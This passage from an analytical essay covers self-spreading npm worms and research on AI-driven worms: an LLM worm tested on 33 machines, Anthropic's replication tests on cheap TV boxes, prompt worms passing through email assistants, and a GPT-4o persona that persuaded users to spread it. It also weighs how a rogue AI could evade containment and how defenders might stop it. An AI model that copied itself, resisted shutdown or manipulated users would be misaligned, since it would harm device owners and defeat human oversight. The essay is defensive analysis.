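Further versions followed in November and December, with code for wiping data. In February 2026 researchers found a similar worm in 19 packages, some with names that imitated popular tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) still called such worms rare. The February worm waited two to four days before spreading from an ordinary developer's computer. It also had a feature that used a language model to disguise its code, but The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026)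 reports that the feature was switched off.

On May 11, 2026, the attackers changed their way in again. They planted code in temporary files that a popular project, TanStack, used when building its packages, rather than starting with a stolen password or token. Eight hours later a developer approved an ordinary change, and the project's release system published the worm with valid proof of origin. The worm left a program on infected computers that erased the user's files if somebody canceled a token the worm had stolen, which is normally the first thing a victim should do. The next day copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub.

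In August a worm called ChainDrop reached even more popular packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the number at over 400. The Russian site SecurityLab first reported more than 1,000 (Antipov, *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, 2026), and twelve days later 444 (Antipov, *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, 2026). These packages are normally installed two billion times a month, or about 46,000 times a minute, but many projects stay on a fixed older version, so the install figure doesn't show how many computers received the worm. Nobody has published a reliable count of those.

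It is therefore unclear whether any of these worms would qualify for Johansmeyer's list, but they do show that self-spreading code has come back. In a personal blog post from October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) says the pattern went "from novel to ordinary" in 2026.

A central registry like npm lets a worm with one stolen token reach a huge number of developers, but it also gives defenders one place to act. npm can delete an infected package for everyone at once, whereas nobody could withdraw Slammer from the internet, and blocking Conficker's domain names took the cooperation of registries around the world. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the infected packages were taken down after the first outbreak, and npm tightened its publishing rules, including a requirement for two-factor authentication. Deleting a package contains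 the worm but does not disinfect a developer's computer or secure a password that has already been stolen.

A registry can also scan packages for malicious code for all its users, as npm does, but the scan can miss even a known worm. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found four releases that npm's scanning had missed, carrying a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

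## What changes when the replicating code can reason?

People rewrote the npm worms between outbreaks, and each version did the same thing on every computer it reached. In June 2026 researchers led by the University of Toronto reported on their adaptive worm, which works out its own attack on each machine. In October Anthropic published tests of whether an AI model could spread through cheap household devices. Both groups worked on isolated machines, and neither produced anything that could do what Slammer or WannaCry did on the open internet. But their results help show which of the defenders' old advantages would remain against code that can reason.

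### Seven days on 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They gave them weaknesses common in company networks, such as unpatched flaws and reused passwords. Then they started the worm on one machine, let it run for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

The worm's language model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and models of that size often write faulty code or repeat attacks that have already failed. Guan and colleagues suspected that these models could reason well enough and mainly lacked technical knowledge. They therefore wrote a harness, a program around the model that divided the work into stages, kept notes on what the worm had found, and gave the model reference material when needed.

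| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained high-level access | 23.1 of 33 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 |

The preprint reports that 73.8 percent of the network was exploited, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. It read the published advisories during the run and used them to work out an attack. Guan and colleagues say it can use a new advisory within hours. When WannaCry struck, many organizations had gone 59 days without patching the flaw it exploited.

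Conditions favored the worm because the researchers had planted the weaknesses and the network was flat, meaning that any machine could reach any other. They call a flat network a worst case. But they gave the worm no means of hiding, and it didn't look for unknown flaws. It left traces that security software could look for, such as new login keys and the same password tried on one machine after another. Outsiders cannot yet check the results because Guan and colleagues have withheld the worm's code and the model's name, though they plan to give vetted researchers access.

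### Fifteen TV boxes

The Toronto worm needed some machines with graphics processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's tests on much weaker hardware. Each test covered a different part of the job:

| Part of the job | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | A model with 26 billion parameters, split among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each | 0.39 tokens per second |
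| Setting one up | A model with 9 billion parameters, installing a working model on unfamiliar hardware | Success on 8 of 9 types |
| Spreading | GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, moving through eight simulated Android devices | All eight reached in four of five trials, seven in the other |

A token is a word or part of a word. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes together could generate about 25,000 words a day, including the model's intermediate reasoning.

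The spreading test looks most like a worm, but GLM-5.2 did not have to break in, because each device had a debugging port that accepted anyone without a password. GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. It takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write, as quoted in Saxton's (2026) *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on his own home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it tried to switch on a garage light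 that doesn't exist.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 in this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They took that rate from a general index of AI ability, which may not track replication ability closely. By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have reported a model of that size completing the sequence. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

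Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the 2017 study of Mirai, was less impressed. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each type of processor. He expects AI to take over some of this work and make it cheaper, but he did not think Anthropic had shown this convincingly, because the network was simulated and the break-in trivial. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois called the findings unsurprising and noted that nobody had independently verified them. In The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), he said the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their attacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, partly supports him. It describes AI speeding up every stage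 of an attack, with people in charge.

### Other replication tests, and worms made of text

The test with the 119-gigabyte weight file came from the research group Palisade in May 2026. Live Science quotes Casanova-Mazet as saying that, within a year, the success rate for the whole sequence rose from 6 to 81 percent with Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 percent with OpenAI's. Both companies keep the weights of those models private, so the agents must have installed a different model.

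RepliBench, an earlier test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power but poor at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. Palisade's figures suggest that copying has since become much easier. Keeping access is harder to judge, because it matters most when people are trying to remove the copies.

Even an unreliable agent can keep a worm spreading. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covers a worm experiment in which about 37 percent of full attacks succeeded. If attempts on different machines are independent, five attempts have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one new copy.

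Some worms could consist entirely of text. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work on prompts that copy themselves through AI email assistants. An assistant reads a message, mistakes part of it for an instruction, and repeats that text in messages that other assistants read. The text cannot plan by itself and relies on the planning ability of each assistant that reads it, much as a biological virus relies on the machinery of the cell it enters. The company that runs the assistants can filter the text for all its customers at once, though a signature may miss a version that an assistant has reworded. A whole chatbot personality can spread in a similar way. *Persona self replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one that arose in OpenAI's GPT-4o and persuaded users to pass on prompts that recreated it. In a laboratory test, the persona, helped by a stronger model, directed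 the retraining of an ordinary copy of GPT-4o to behave like the persona. It did the same with an unrelated model, but the match was less exact.

### Three places where the model could run

Defenders had five main advantages against earlier worms. They could read the code, which did not change. They could patch the one or few flaws it used. They had weeks before a person released a better version. They could often cut the worm off from that person. And few people could write the exploits a major worm needed. How well these advantages hold against a rogue AI depends on where its model runs.

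- *On its developer's servers.* The weights stay in the company's data center, and the AI attacks other machines from there.
- *Through stolen access.* A program on hijacked machines sends its questions to a commercial AI service, using stolen login details. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists this among the threats Anthropic describes. Only the program and its notes spread, and the model stays with the provider.
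- *On hijacked machines.* The AI carries open weights with it, as the Toronto worm did.

| Defenders' advantage | Developer's servers | Stolen access | Hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, fixed code | Lost, but the developer can keep full records | Lost, but the provider can see the queries | Mostly lost, though the weight file is easy to recognize |
| One flaw to patch | Lost | Lost | Weakened |
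| Slow human adaptation | Lost | Lost | Weakened, because the hardware is slow |
| A channel to cut | Strong | Partial | Mostly lost |
| Scarce exploits | Weakest | Depends on the provider's safeguards | Partly kept, until small models improve |

These are judgments drawn from the experiments and from the history of earlier worms. Nobody has tested the combinations directly.

### Reading the code

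Once the groups at MIT and Berkeley had decompiled the Morris worm, they knew what every copy could do. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict from them what the model will do on an unfamiliar machine. Defenders could run a captured copy a thousand times and record what it usually tries, but that would give them only probabilities, and a copy carrying different notes might act differently.

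Logs can partly replace the missing knowledge. A developer can log everything its model receives and produces, and so can a commercial provider once it knows which account to look at. These logs might show which machines the AI planned to attack next, whereas decompiling Conficker never revealed its operators' next targets. But nobody keeps logs for a model running on someone's TV box, and even where logs exist, the model's written reasoning may leave things out.

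A model running on hijacked machines has to store its weights somewhere, and they are easy for a scanner to detect because they take up billions of bytes and are the same in every copy. An attacker could disguise them by encrypting the file or storing the numbers in another format, but could not make the file much smaller without making the model worse. Finding the weights on a TV box or a security camera would be strong evidence of an infection, but finding them on an ordinary computer would not prove one, since many people run the same open-weight model legitimately.

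### Patching one flaw among many

If owners have fixed a flaw on 90 percent of machines, a worm that relies on that flaw can enter the other 10 percent. An AI that knows ten such flaws can enter any machine with at least one of them unfixed, which is 65 percent of machines (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if owners fix each flaw independently of the others. In the growth equation, the AI would also spread 6.5 times as fast as a worm with one flaw that probed at the same rate. The real difference would be smaller, because people who neglect one patch tend to neglect the others.

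Patching works the same way wherever the model runs, but a developer's best model could find more ways into a machine than one small enough to run on stolen hardware. The Toronto worm did well with a small model partly because its harness supplied the knowledge the model lacked.

Defenses that don't depend on a particular flaw remain more effective. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic division of the network into segments would have substantially limited their worm. They also recommend that every machine check identity afresh for each request, so that hijacking one computer doesn't give access to the others. Manufacturers of household devices can stop using factory passwords, which Mirai used to get in. Britain already bans them, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

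### Adapting in hours

Conficker's operators released their second version 38 days after the first, and version C, a major rewrite, about nine weeks after that. The Toronto worm could revise a failed attack while still working on the same machine. A stronger model running on its developer's or a commercial provider's fast servers might need only minutes to do the same.

Language models run slowly on hijacked household devices. From the measured speed of the TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman estimate that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a working model on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours. A worm with fixed code does the equivalent in seconds if the device is of the expected type. On any other type, it fails every time until a person steps in, so even a model that takes 150 hours is an improvement there.

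Copies also have to share what they learn. In one of Anthropic's tests, successive copies of the smaller model left notes about what had and hadn't worked. The success rate for setup rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої*. Such notes pass only from a copy to its successors, so copies elsewhere would have to learn the same lessons themselves.

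The copies would need a channel between them to pool their knowledge, and defenders could feed false notes into it, as they fed false addresses to GameOver Zeus. Signatures protected Conficker from forged orders because only its operators had the private key. But every reasoning copy would need a key to sign its own notes, and defenders could take one from any machine they captured.

### Cutting the channel

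Defenders are in the best position when an AI runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can shut down or disconnect those servers, which stops every attack that depends on the model. This requires someone to notice the problem and be willing to act, and the AI might try to prevent that. Defenders lose this advantage as soon as a usable copy of the weights exists outside those servers.

Stolen access is harder to cut off because an AI may hold many stolen accounts. If it holds 20, and providers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one within a month, they have only a 12 percent chance of finding them all in that time. As with Conficker's domain names, one missed account may be enough. The program can also switch to another company's model almost as easily as it can change its instructions, as a comment on the LessWrong post *Personality self replicators* points out. But cutting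 off the last account would achieve more than blocking domain names did against Conficker, whose copies kept infecting other machines without their operators. A program that depends on an outside model for every decision could then do only what somebody had already written into it.

When a worm runs on hijacked machines, defenders have no outside channel to cut. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not have stopped their worm, and Zhou and Freeman expect the same of a swarm of household devices. "Prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay," they advise in a passage quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

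But the copies depend on one another. In the Toronto experiment, the small devices were useless without an infected machine with a graphics processor, so defenders could look for those machines first. A model split among 15 TV boxes needs all of them. If owners unplugged or cleaned one box in ten at random, only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent, of the groups would still be complete. The AI could keep spare boxes or form new groups, but it would have to hijack more devices and send more data.

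### When exploits stop being scarce

The Toronto worm needed no hard-to-get exploit because its targets had well-known weaknesses, as many real machines do. To get into millions of well-maintained computers, a worm would still need what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, and those have been rare.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model changed this in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos found flaws in major software that had gone unnoticed for 10 or 20 years. The oldest, now patched, had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The developers of a model like this are the people best placed to stop it, but they would therefore also face the AI with the most exploits. A commercial provider can train its models to refuse to develop exploits and watch for customers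 who get around the refusals. A model running on hijacked TV boxes is far weaker, but it can still use an exploit that a stronger model has written.

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters what would happen if elite exploits became easier to write. Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 in which access to leading AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop such an exploit within three months. They also had to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

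Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major attack, gives an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about what states would be willing to do and what moderately capable groups could do. Halstead and Righetti treat the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents had also read an early version of Halstead and Righetti's report, so their agreement with it about the size of the risk is not independent confirmation. The survey was about people who use AI to write ordinary worms, so it measures what defenders would lose if exploits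 became plentiful and does not cover worms that reason.

The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think AI has reached that level, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable equivalent would reach it.

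### Large files and slow copying

A reasoning worm has to carry much more than a fixed one. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, about 35 million times the size of Slammer. Uploading it from a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take almost an hour and a half. Copies could download the weights from a public website instead, but the website's owner could block the downloads.

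The traffic would be visible. TechRadar mentions two signs that Anthropic expects defenders to look for: files of several gigabytes arriving on newly infected devices, and unusual traffic between devices that share a model. An AI could spread the transfers over weeks to hide them, but that would slow its growth.

Hijacked household devices also provide little computing power. Zhou and Freeman calculate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, the copies would do the work of roughly 40 H100 chips, which AI companies use by the thousand. According to The Herald, the researchers call their estimates of the spread rough because they are based on one kind of device and one past botnet.

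Tom's Hardware points out that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 years of work. That total is correct, but the elapsed time would be shorter because the copies work at the same time. Growing from one group of 15 boxes to 133,000 groups takes 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that would take 7 to 15 weeks, assuming that break-ins and file transfers take no time and nobody removes any copies.

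The Toronto worm was faster. It reached half of its 33 machines in about five days, so K in the growth equation was ln(33)/5, or 0.7 per day. The number of infected machines doubled about once a day at first, and each infected machine took about 34 hours to infect another. The equation predicts 26 infected machines after seven days, but the worm reached only 20.4, presumably because the remaining machines were harder to enter.

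People could therefore have kept this worm below the epidemic threshold by cleaning or disconnecting each infected machine within about 34 hours on average, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer. A company with a working security team can react in 34 hours if it notices the infection, and it probably would because this worm didn't hide. Guan and colleagues expect the available time to shrink as models and hardware become faster.

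An attacker could also avoid most of these drawbacks by combining both types of code. Tom's Hardware suggests a worm that uses conventional code for routine work and an AI only for unexpected problems. Most copies would be small and fast, and a model on one good server could study the failures and send out new exploits. The AI would do the job that Conficker's operators did. Defenders could again cut the channel between the server and the worm, but they might have to do it within hours instead of weeks.

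### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix flaws in a network before an attacker arrives. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Competitors' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them without human help.

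Writing patches was seldom the bottleneck for defenders, however. Slammer's victims had six months to install one. Large institutions test patches before installing them, and AI could shorten that delay by doing the testing. It can do little for a TV box whose manufacturer publishes no updates. AI-assisted patching therefore protects well-maintained computers best and leaves the devices on which Anthropic's replicator would run about as exposed as before.

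Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about a policy that gives vetted defenders unrestricted access to a new model four months before anyone can download it, and about keeping models private with safeguards against misuse. The median expert and the median forecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk from worms, but estimates of the effect varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Others expected the safeguards to stop mainly beginners, because skilled attackers would get around them.

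### Releasing a program to fight the AI

Vermeer's RAND paper on countering a rogue AI considers more drastic measures. Shutting down the internet would keep an AI from reaching new machines and cut the links between TV boxes in different homes that run one AI model together. But it would also stop patches and warnings, as the mail shutdowns of 1988 did on a small scale, and a copy that fits on one computer would still be there when the connections returned. Another measure, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, would damage the defenders' electronics along with everyone else's.

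Vermeer also considers defensive replicators, programs that would spread by themselves and either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Import AI similarly predicts that people will release AI agents that act as "white blood cells" on the internet.

A defensive program with fixed code would have the advantage of speed over a rogue AI. A counter-worm released late against Blaster could at best spread as fast as Blaster had. But suppose that a rogue AI has 10,000 machines and doubles every three days, and that defenders release a simple worm that starts on ten machines and doubles every hour. The worm would reach 10,000 machines in about ten hours, while the AI grew by 10 percent. To keep the AI from using a TV box, the worm might only need to fill enough of the memory that the model no longer fits, though the box might then be of little use to its owner.

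The worm would still need a way into those machines. Hajime and Adylkuzz both used fixed code to block other malware from entering the machines they infected, and a reasoning AI could do the same on each device as soon as it detected a competitor. A defensive program that could reason might find another way in, but it would need a large model of its own and would lose its advantage in speed. If it went wrong, defenders would have two AI systems to contain.

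Bontchev's objections apply to both versions. Nobody could test either one on every device it might reach, and Welchia did much of its harm through traffic that its author had meant to be harmless. The devices' owners would not have agreed to either version, and no court could authorize one worldwide.
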